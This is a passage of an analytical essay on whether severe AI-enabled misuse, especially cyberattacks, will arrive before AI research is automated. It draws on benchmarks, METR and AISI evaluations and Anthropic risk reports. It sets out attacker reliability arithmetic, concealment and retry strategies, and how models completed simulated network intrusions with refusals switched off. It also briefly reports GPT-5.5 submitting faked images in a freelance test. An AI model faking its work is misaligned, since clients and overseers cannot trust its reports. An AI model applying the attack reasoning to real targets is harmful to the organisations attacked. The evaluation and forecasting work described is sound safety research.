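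Researchers disagree even about the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), Ilić found one in the same year, and Epoch later found two. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to changes in the set of AI systems that researchers tested. Each factor describes how a particular group of models differ from one another, and the next generation may differ in other ways. The data also mostly lack measures of the abilities needed only for misuse. For example, the benchmarks with the most weight in Epoch's two components don't test whether a model can deceive a suspicious bank clerk or keep up a false identity for months.

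### Why correlated abilities can arrive years apart

Even if models' research and misuse abilities were perfectly correlated, automated research and large-scale misuse could become possible at different times. Epoch's method gives each benchmark its own difficulty, so tasks that rely on one general ability can have very different thresholds. Suppose running a large fraud had a difficulty of 150 on such a scale and replacing a research team had a difficulty of 170. Models that were better at one would be better at the other, but fraud would become possible first, and replacing a research team would have to wait until models gained another 20 points.

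Nobody knows where either threshold lies. Even if we did, the index wouldn't measure the distance between them well, because its intervals depend on modelling assumptions. *General capability*, an essay on this problem, compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

METR's 2025 reanalysis of nine existing benchmarks gives examples of abilities that rise together at different levels. Time horizons were about 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, mathematics contests and scientific questions. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were far shorter but grew at a similar rate. If horizons double every four months, an ability with a horizon 50 times shorter needs between five and six doublings to reach the leading ability's current level. That takes nearly two years, which agrees with METR's own estimate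 of the lag.

If dangerous misuse capabilities arrived that far ahead of automated AI research and someone promptly used them, an 18-month response would come in time, and even the weak version of the argument would be false.

Abilities can also improve at different rates. METR estimated that Tesla's self-driving software improved by 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. Over two years, an ability that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows about 2.3-fold. Models would still rank in the same order on both abilities, so the rank correlation would be perfect even as the gap between the abilities widened.

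These estimates are noisy, and METR cautions against relying on any single benchmark. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer-use tests, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which better software might fix fairly quickly. Self-driving is perhaps the better comparison for misuse because other road users act unpredictably, though they aren't usually trying to defeat the car.

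Types of misuse may also differ in how easily models can be trained for them. AI companies increasingly train models by rewarding success, which is easiest when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI suggests that the recent acceleration in AI progress may not extend to tasks whose correctness is hard to verify. It is easy to check whether a model has broken into a test computer, but hard to check whether it has changed a population's beliefs or chosen a good research direction. Models could therefore learn to hack before they can automate research, while influence operations would have to wait for much the same judgement that research needs.

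### General paid work

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work than most benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work on each project with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

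The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on an update to the index. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November.

Scores on checkable work were much higher. In July, the best agent could satisfy a client on fewer than one freelance project in six, while the best model scored 56% on MirrorCode. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode as a test of rebuilding real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The obstacle in freelance projects seems to be the kind of work, such as using specialist design software and noticing when the result looks wrong. Project length does not explain the difference. *AI R&D-relevant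 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November the longest time horizon of a public model on METR's checkable tasks was 27 hours. A model with that horizon should complete an 11.5-hour task more often than not, yet the best agent still failed most of the freelance projects. 新智元 also reports that projects that took people longer were not reliably harder for AI.

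Agents were especially poor at recognising bad work. When the Center for AI Safety replaced human reviewers with AI ones, the AI reviewers ranked the models roughly correctly but overstated the pass rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images, and the only way to catch this was to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry. An AI company that automates its research and a criminal who leaves agents to run his operation unsupervised both need agents that can recognise bad work.

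The index is only an indirect measure of readiness for crime. Its freelance projects don't test whether a model can succeed while people try to stop it, as they would with a crime. Many of the projects are also visual, whereas market manipulation is probably closer to banking than to animation. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a leaderboard with tasks that Mercor's own experts help to write, lists a best score of 75.5% on multi-hour work in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. Real office work seems to be harder than that score suggests. Kelly Hong (2026) of Epoch AI, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own staff, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index.

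The index is evidence for both sides. The gap between the 41.3% score and scores on checkable tasks suggests that AI abilities are at least partly separate. But the score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, so an ability that lags badly one year may not lag by much the next. Some of the rise came from better scaffolds, an improvement a criminal could also buy. In the July tests, a second agent played a demanding client and sent poor work back for repair, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project while other models could spend $50.

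### How much reliability misuse needs

Repeated attempts can make up for an unreliable agent in some operations but not in others. If an operation has 50 steps that must all succeed, an agent with 99% reliability per step completes it with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. With 95% reliability per step, the probability is 0.95^50, or about 7.7%.

One attacker might try the operation on 100 independent targets and not mind which attempts succeed, while another might need to succeed against five particular targets at once.

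| Reliability per step | One operation succeeds | Expected successes in 100 attempts | All five chosen targets succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.7% | about 8 | about 3 in a million |
| 99% | 61% | about 61 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 95% | about 95 | 78% |

With the least reliable agent, the first attacker can expect about eight successes, while the second has almost no chance. The second needs about 99.7% reliability per step for an even chance of succeeding against all five targets, because his five operations total 250 steps.

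The calculation assumes that both the steps and the targets are independent, but targets often aren't. If all five use the same software and the agent's only likely mistake is to misunderstand that software, the five attempts will succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the second attacker's chance of success is 7.7%, the same as for one target. The first attacker's expected number of successes is still eight, but the actual number will be either a hundred or zero.

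Recovering from mistakes matters as much as avoiding them. An agent that gets 5% of its steps wrong but fixes four out of five mistakes is left with errors in only 1% of its steps, so it does as well as an agent with 99% reliability. An agent can rewrite a faulty program repeatedly, but some mistakes can't be undone, such as setting off an alarm that alerts a security team.

Concealment can make the second attacker's problem more like the first's. If he can break into the five targets one at a time, stay hidden in each and strike when he has them all, he can retry each target until he gets in. At 7.7% per attempt, that takes an average of about 13 attempts per target, or 65 altogether. But his agent must then fail about a dozen times per target without anyone noticing, and such an agent may be harder to build than one that rarely fails.

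This divides misuse fairly clearly into kinds that tolerate failure and kinds that need several things to succeed together. The first group includes mass fraud, extorting whichever companies are badly defended, and inflating the price of any one of several hundred obscure shares. The second includes blacking out several electricity grids in the same hour and moving a large market on a chosen day, where the trades, the false news and the escape with the money all have to work. Influence operations fall into both groups, because fake accounts are expendable but an operation to change the result of one election has one target and a deadline.

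AI research can also tolerate failed experiments, but not a wrong conclusion that everyone believes, because later work will build on it. An agent is therefore reliable enough for research if it can carry a project of several weeks to a sound result without a person checking each step. Misuse in which every part must succeed requires close to the same reliability, so the premise that the two share a bottleneck is plausible in that case. Misuse that works even if some attempts fail requires less, so agents too unreliable for research could carry it out.

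Benchmarks may exaggerate how close AI is to either large-scale misuse or automated research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can handle with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks AI could handle at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. One objection Naam lists is that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If he is roughly right, though, attackers who need high reliability and companies that want to automate research will both wait longer than benchmarks suggest, which doesn't by itself change which capability arrives first.

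### Whether only the demanding kinds do severe damage

People who expect AI research to be automated first can accept this division and reply that only minor misuse tolerates failure. On this view, causing $10 billion or more in damage takes an operation that can't tolerate failure, so the premise that misuse needs the same abilities as AI research holds for every case that matters.

The reply works well against crimes that add up one victim at a time. If each success costs the victim $1 million, severe damage of $10 billion takes 10,000 successes, or about 130,000 attempts at a 7.7% success rate. At $50 million each, it takes 200 successes and about 2,600 attempts. Agents could make that many attempts, but there may not be enough rich and careless targets, and the remaining targets would improve their defences long before the total reached $10 billion. Even if it did, people might reasonably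 disagree about whether thousands of separate thefts amount to one severe event.

The reply is much weaker where one success spreads by itself, as it did with NotPetya. An attacker who wanted to repeat that could try 100 software suppliers and would need to get into only one. With a 7.7% chance of success per attempt, his chance of getting into at least one is above 99.9% if the attempts are independent. He also needs malicious software that spreads quickly and does lasting damage. The Russian military built NotPetya, so it is poor evidence that such software is easy to build. But he needs to build it only once, and he can test it privately and discard versions that fail.

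The claim that large-scale misuse needs the same abilities as AI research is most plausible for operations with a fixed target or a deadline, including the most ambitious attempts to swing an election or move a market. It is least plausible for cyberattacks that copy themselves or spread through a common supplier, because a system with one unusually strong skill might cause severe damage even if many of its attempts fail.

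## Whether AI research is being automated first

The argument's third premise is that where misuse needs the same abilities as AI research, AI research will be automated first. The main reason to expect this is that AI companies are trying much harder to automate their own work than anyone is trying to automate crime.

### Why AI research might come first

AI research suits agents well because it gives quick results, needs no physical presence, and often lets a computer check the work. For example, a computer can test whether new training code reaches the same score with less computing power. But hacking has the same advantages, so the best reasons to expect AI research to be automated first are AI companies' priorities and their early access to new models.

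*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (Daniel Paleka, 2025) argues that every company with serious hopes of leading in AI is focused on automating its own research. Faster research helps a company speed up its research further. Paleka thinks that until this stops helping, the company has little reason to automate anything else except to bring in money.

The companies also have good training material. Their researchers work at keyboards, so a company can record what they do and train models to imitate it. It can also produce many practice tasks that can be scored, such as running an experiment from finished code or spotting an anomaly in data. Criminal gangs presumably don't keep comparable records of how they launder money or share them with AI developers.

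Companies then use the resulting models before anyone else. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) says the company used Claude Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, as it had with its other leading models. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Companies can also run their models on a far larger scale. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), estimates that they have something like 10,000 times the computing power available to ordinary users. However, early access only delays misuse and doesn't make it harder.

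### Steady progress in research, sudden progress elsewhere

Paleka predicts the pace of progress from the companies' priorities. Because so many people work constantly on automating AI research, they find the easy gains quickly, and whatever agents still can't do is probably hard. Automation of research should therefore advance fairly steadily. In other fields, easy gains may go unclaimed for years because the people able to claim them are busy. Once companies have automated research, they can turn to those fields, where jobs will change much more abruptly. Paleka expected a year or two in which public models could do far more outside AI research than anyone had got them to do.

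Paleka supports this with a history of how AI systems gained their abilities. At first, developers built or trained a separate system for each task. Between 2019 and 2023, they trained models on broad internet text, and the models improved at almost everything without anyone targeting particular skills. Since then, progress has again come from data and practice tasks that developers choose deliberately. Paleka doubts that broad improvement will return on the same scale, because he thinks the remaining abilities are more specialised and less related to one another. His view is close to the "contingent" world in Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark scores, where abilities rise together only because developers work to improve each one.

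Paleka's examples are a teacher and a fiction writer, and he doesn't apply the argument to crime. If it does apply, it supports the third premise. It also gives a reason to expect little warning, because an ability nobody had trained, such as deceiving bank staff, might stay poor for years and then become excellent within months.

One problem with extending the argument this way is that if public models can do much more than their developers have gotten them to do, a patient criminal might develop those abilities himself, well before anyone has automated research. So an ability that developers have neglected is safe only if it is also hard to develop.

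Paleka's exception for work that brings in money has also turned out to be large. Agents improved rapidly at the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects before any company had fully automated its research, so progress in other fields evidently did not depend on full automation.

### Taste, and the short step from coding to hacking

Paleka himself says nobody really knows how to train a model to have research taste or come up with ideas, which is the main obstacle to full automation. He expects companies to try reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, on the whole process from idea to result. But evidence about whether an idea was good is sparse and arrives long after the idea itself, so the model would get few rewards to learn from. The quick feedback that makes AI research attractive to automate comes mainly from the engineering, and much less from choosing what to study.

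Paleka still expects large gains, because companies can leave the ideas to people and automate the work around them. Agents can write code from instructions, run experiments, look for bugs and raise the alarm when something goes wrong. A standard formula for this kind of speed-up, Amdahl's law, is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the work that AI takes over and s is how many times faster AI does that share. If agents do 80% of a researcher's work ten times as fast, the researcher gets through about 3.6 times as much. Even if the agents did their share instantly, the speed-up could not exceed five, because the remaining 20% would still go at human speed. A lack of taste therefore limits what partial automation can achieve, but the limit may be quite high.

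The skills agents acquire on the way to automating AI research are also very useful for hacking. To find a flaw in a program, an agent reads the code, guesses which input the programmer didn't expect, writes and runs a few lines of code that send it, and revises the guess. Fixing a bug involves nearly the same steps, and in both cases running the code quickly shows whether the attempt worked. So a company that trains a model to write and repair software for its researchers also makes it better at breaking into software, even if it doesn't intend to.

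This has already affected the order of events. Anthropic held back Mythos because of its hacking ability, and four months later the company still judged that AI had not doubled the speed of its research. Fraud and influence operations depend less on code than hacking does, so the third premise is more plausible for them.

### The length of task that models can complete

AI is improving quickly at the technical side of research. In METR's latest measurements, Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, a public model had reached 27 hours, measured on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Another year of doubling every 3.6 months would bring the horizon to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.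 On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. METR's analysis treats the time people take on each task as exact, although some estimates come from very few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if all the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

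Equal multiples of the time horizon also aren't equally difficult to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress less impressive. Outside the two-to-30-minute range, however, difficulty rises fairly evenly with the logarithm of human time, so his result gives little reason to discount the recent gains.

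METR's figures are less informative about judgement, where models did worse. They failed to design a useful evaluation and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, though.

### What agents finish at OpenAI

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's agents completed tasks from the company's own research, which are probably messier than METR's. Of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March.

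On the simple curve used earlier to explain time horizons, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete a three-hour task 90% of the time. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but it is consistent with Naam's finding that benchmarks make AI look more capable than it is at real work. The 46% is also a share of the tasks researchers chose to delegate, not of all research, and they presumably keep the tasks they consider hopeless for an agent.

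Success rates varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models. The lower figure is for programming, which doesn't fit well with the idea that agents can do the engineering and lack only research taste.

An agent that fails more than half the time can still save its user a lot of work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person does the task himself whenever the agent fails. With a success rate of 23%, delegating saves an average of 11 minutes per task. Doubling the success rate to 46% raises the saving to 53 minutes, almost five times as much. This may help explain why the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

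Partial automation can become valuable rather suddenly, long before anyone would trust an agent to work unsupervised. OpenAI said in September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Tests of open-ended research

The best evidence about what agents still lack comes from a test that Kirgis and colleagues call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the questions of two unpublished papers, so it couldn't look up the findings. The original authors had spent months on the same problems and had submitted the papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They reviewed the agent's answers as they would a conference submission. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for AI models, further credit for running experiments, and access to the open web. After some trial runs, the team chose Claude Opus 4.8 for both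 papers, and it later repeated one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The reviewers gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both without hesitation. The agents started well, with ideas much like those of the original authors. But they tested these ideas on small datasets that were hand-picked or synthetic, and they dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They also ignored explicit instructions, including the length limit, so the conference would have rejected both papers on technical grounds.

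The team had told the agents to get comments from AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents added caveats and carried on. AI reviewers had often failed to notice bad work in the Remote Labor Index tests, but here they noticed it and the agents still couldn't find a better approach. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways, which makes it less likely that the software around Opus 4.8 caused the failures.

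Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Blind review avoids those biases but is very noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and publicise only the ones that get in. Sakana's AI Scientist, for example, produced three papers for a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold, which is weak evidence that the system could do good research reliably.

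Agents do much better on tasks where success can be measured with a number. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat human experts at a fixed target, such as training a small language model more efficiently. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine Claude agents ran an AI safety project from start to finish, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Kirgis and colleagues appear to include the same project in their list, classed as a task that a program could score. OpenAI announced in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the model's 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

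Stronger models have since replaced the two that Kirgis and colleagues tested, so newer agents may do better. The same weaknesses would hamper a long influence operation, but the engineering the agents completed without help is closer to what a cyberattack needs.

### Anthropic's reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and these reports show that it has become difficult to tell how much AI research has been automated. In February the company rated the risk from automated research as very low because it believed Opus 4.6 was far from able to do all of its researchers' work.

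Anthropic's own tests gave this judgement little support. Opus 4.6 got close to the maximum score on most tasks in one internal set of AI research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 threshold below which Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic did not see its models clearly improving faster than before, but it had low confidence in that estimate.

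The case therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. According to Anthropic, none of them thought the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher, even with three months of improvements to the surrounding tools. They said it could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked taste. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

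METR, which had access to some unpublished material, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR considered the survey too small and its questions too coarse, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence from after Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model couldn't automate research.

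METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. This soon became the main issue. The Decoder (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into production. The amount of code is a poor measure of research progress, but better measures were running out. *Autonomy Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's assessments, reports that Claude Mythos Preview beat the best human results on every task in the company's automated research tests. The tests could no longer distinguish between strong models.

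Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic was saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged. One security blogger wrote, in a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction.

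The private version of that report was less definite about the factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, and also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

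METR published that review in November together with the results of a much larger investigation. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

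The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when they included models from other companies. The public also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

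Even so, the result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra read her METR colleagues' report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks the data on unreleased models show that the pace has changed, though he accepts that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably conclude that it had not, apart from a jump when Mythos appeared.

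The doubling is consistent with the poor results Kirgis and colleagues obtained. Paleka had argued in 2025 that a model's failure to do research alone reveals very little about how much it speeds up a company's researchers. In the November findings, people still choose the questions and AI does a growing share of everything else, as he would have predicted.

### Which degree of automation counts

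AI has partly automated AI research but has not fully automated it. How far it has got depends on the standard:

| Degree of automation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI writes most of a leading company's code | Reached at Anthropic by the middle of the year |
| Agents finish most delegated two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided | Nearly reached at OpenAI, at 46% |
| AI progress at a company doubles, largely because of AI | Probably reached at Anthropic for well-defined tasks |
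| Agents answer open-ended questions well enough for a top conference | Not reached by Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol |
| AI could replace all research staff | Not reached |

Anthropic has probably met the acceleration test for its research threshold, or come very close, but it hasn't met the second test, because it still can't replace its researchers with AI. That may change soon. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

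Suppose AI agents carried out a $10 billion attack in early 2027. Someone who dates automation from when AI began writing most of the code would say that misuse came second, as forecasters had predicted. But the strong version of the argument is about full automation, and the attack would refute that version by coming before it.

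## What AI systems can do in cyberattack tests

If severe autonomous misuse arrives before AI companies fully automate their research, it will probably be a cyberattack. Hacking draws on the programming skills that these companies train hardest, and a tester can easily check whether a break-in worked. This makes hacking the hardest test of the claim that automated research comes first. If the claim holds for hacking, it probably holds for fraud and influence operations too, though it could still be true of them even if it fails for hacking.

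Most of the public results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before and after release. Its tests and those of other organisations vary in realism, from small puzzles to whole simulated companies.

### Isolated puzzles

In the simplest tests, an agent attacks one small system to reach a hidden piece of data. This takes skills such as finding weaknesses in a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI grades these tasks by the experience a person would need, and the hardest, expert-level tasks typically require ten years or more. AISI reported that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on these tasks and Claude Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Anthropic held back from the public, had 68.6%, according to Digital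 Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some people took near-ties like this one as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos. They may be right about Anthropic, but it is not reassuring that two companies reached the same level in the same month.

A puzzle tests one skill at a time, and the agent can count on the system having a flaw, whereas a real attacker may spend a week on a system without finding one. In a puzzle, nobody is watching for the agent, and the data it reaches is worthless.

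### Flaws in real software

In a harder test, the agent attacks real products with no planted weaknesses. The security company Irregular runs a set of such challenges, called FrontierCyber, and reports results from it in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Some challenges require the agent to discover a new flaw, while others can be solved by exploiting a known one in a realistic system.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
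|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Either there were too few challenges for the difference to mean much, or Irregular's ratings are a poor guide to what is difficult for AI. But the failures at the top level suggest that neither model could yet successfully attack the best-protected products.

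Success in these tests is more worrying than success at a puzzle because the flaws also exist in software outside the test. But a flaw is useful to an attacker only if organisations worth attacking run the software and haven't patched it. The attacker also has to get from the compromised program to something valuable.

### Simulated company networks

A real break-in takes many linked steps, so testers also build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must attack from start to finish. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. In both ranges, the designers left a vulnerable route for agents to find.

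AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, represents the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with no planted route and much stronger security. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two models solved the range the first time AISI used it, although AISI had spent five months building it and expected it to stay difficult for some time.

| Model | Range | Full completions |
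|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to solve Zero Energy, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row don't prove near-perfect reliability, since a model with a 78% success rate would get the same result about once in 20 tries. But a criminal who could afford several attempts wouldn't need a success rate above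 78%.

The two Astra models got into the network by forming hypotheses about it, running experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its ranges before. It looks a good deal like research, which suggests that breaking into a well-protected network needs some of the same abilities, as the idea of a shared bottleneck implies. It evidently doesn't need all of them, because these models cannot yet replace an AI company's researchers.

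The test was still much easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the limitations that AISI acknowledged. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to notice an intruder and respond, so an agent could spend 15 hours trying things without anyone stopping it. A setup mistake also gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, roughly as if an accomplice had already got them inside, though they still had no login details. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users or cloud systems, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

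AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with hacking, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get them to do. Completing a range doesn't show that an agent could cause severe damage either. Stealing one company's research might be worth millions to a rival, which is far less than $10 billion.

OpenAI nevertheless rates both its GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. One criterion for that rating is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. AISI considers its own results consistent with the rating. OpenAI published the rating on November 17, 2026, about 16 months before the date by which it hopes to have an automated AI researcher. By OpenAI's standards, then, a dangerous hacking ability has arrived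 before automated AI research.

Attackers can also improve their chances by spending more on computing power. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used on an attempt added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. A criminal with a large budget can therefore do better than the standard test results suggest, although each further improvement costs much more than the last.

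### Time horizons for hacking and for AI research

Time horizons allow the most direct comparison between hacking and the technical side of AI research. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures them at an 80% success rate instead of METR's usual 50%. AISI timed experts on over a third of its puzzles and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

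| Who measured it | Kind of task | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Cyber | 50% | 5.7 months |
| METR's data, as AISI analysed them | Software | 80% | 4.2 months |
| METR, November 2026 | Largely software | 50% | 3.6 months |

The software horizons seem to be growing slightly faster, but the difference is too small to rely on. When AISI left out one model at a time, its 4.7-month estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. The cyber estimates also predate the largest jumps. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above AISI's trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

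AISI can't easily update the figure, because its puzzles have become too easy. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens on each attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of text that companies use to measure and price a model's work.) Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

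The levels are harder to compare than the growth rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the AI safety firm Lyptus Research, which tested ten professional security experts along with the models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026, succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours. If that three-hour horizon kept doubling every 5.7 months, it would have reached about nine hours by November, a third of the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues measured on METR's checkable tasks.

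However, Lyptus allowed its models only two million tokens per task. When it reran GPT-5.3 Codex's failed tasks with a budget of ten million, the horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to an anonymous summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. The same extrapolation from 10.5 hours gives about 31 hours by November, slightly above METR's figure. Rerunning only the failures favors the model, because it gets a second try as well as a larger budget. Still, the token budget affects the estimate more than the choice between hacking and software tasks does.

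If the two horizons are about equal, the activity with shorter tasks should become possible first. The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours, and Mythos Preview completed it in April. The two research papers in Kirgis and colleagues' test had taken people months, and models newer than Mythos Preview failed to produce acceptable answers. Breaking into a modest network therefore comes well before doing AI research unaided, but this conclusion does not extend to hacking operations that take months.

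### Models that anyone can download

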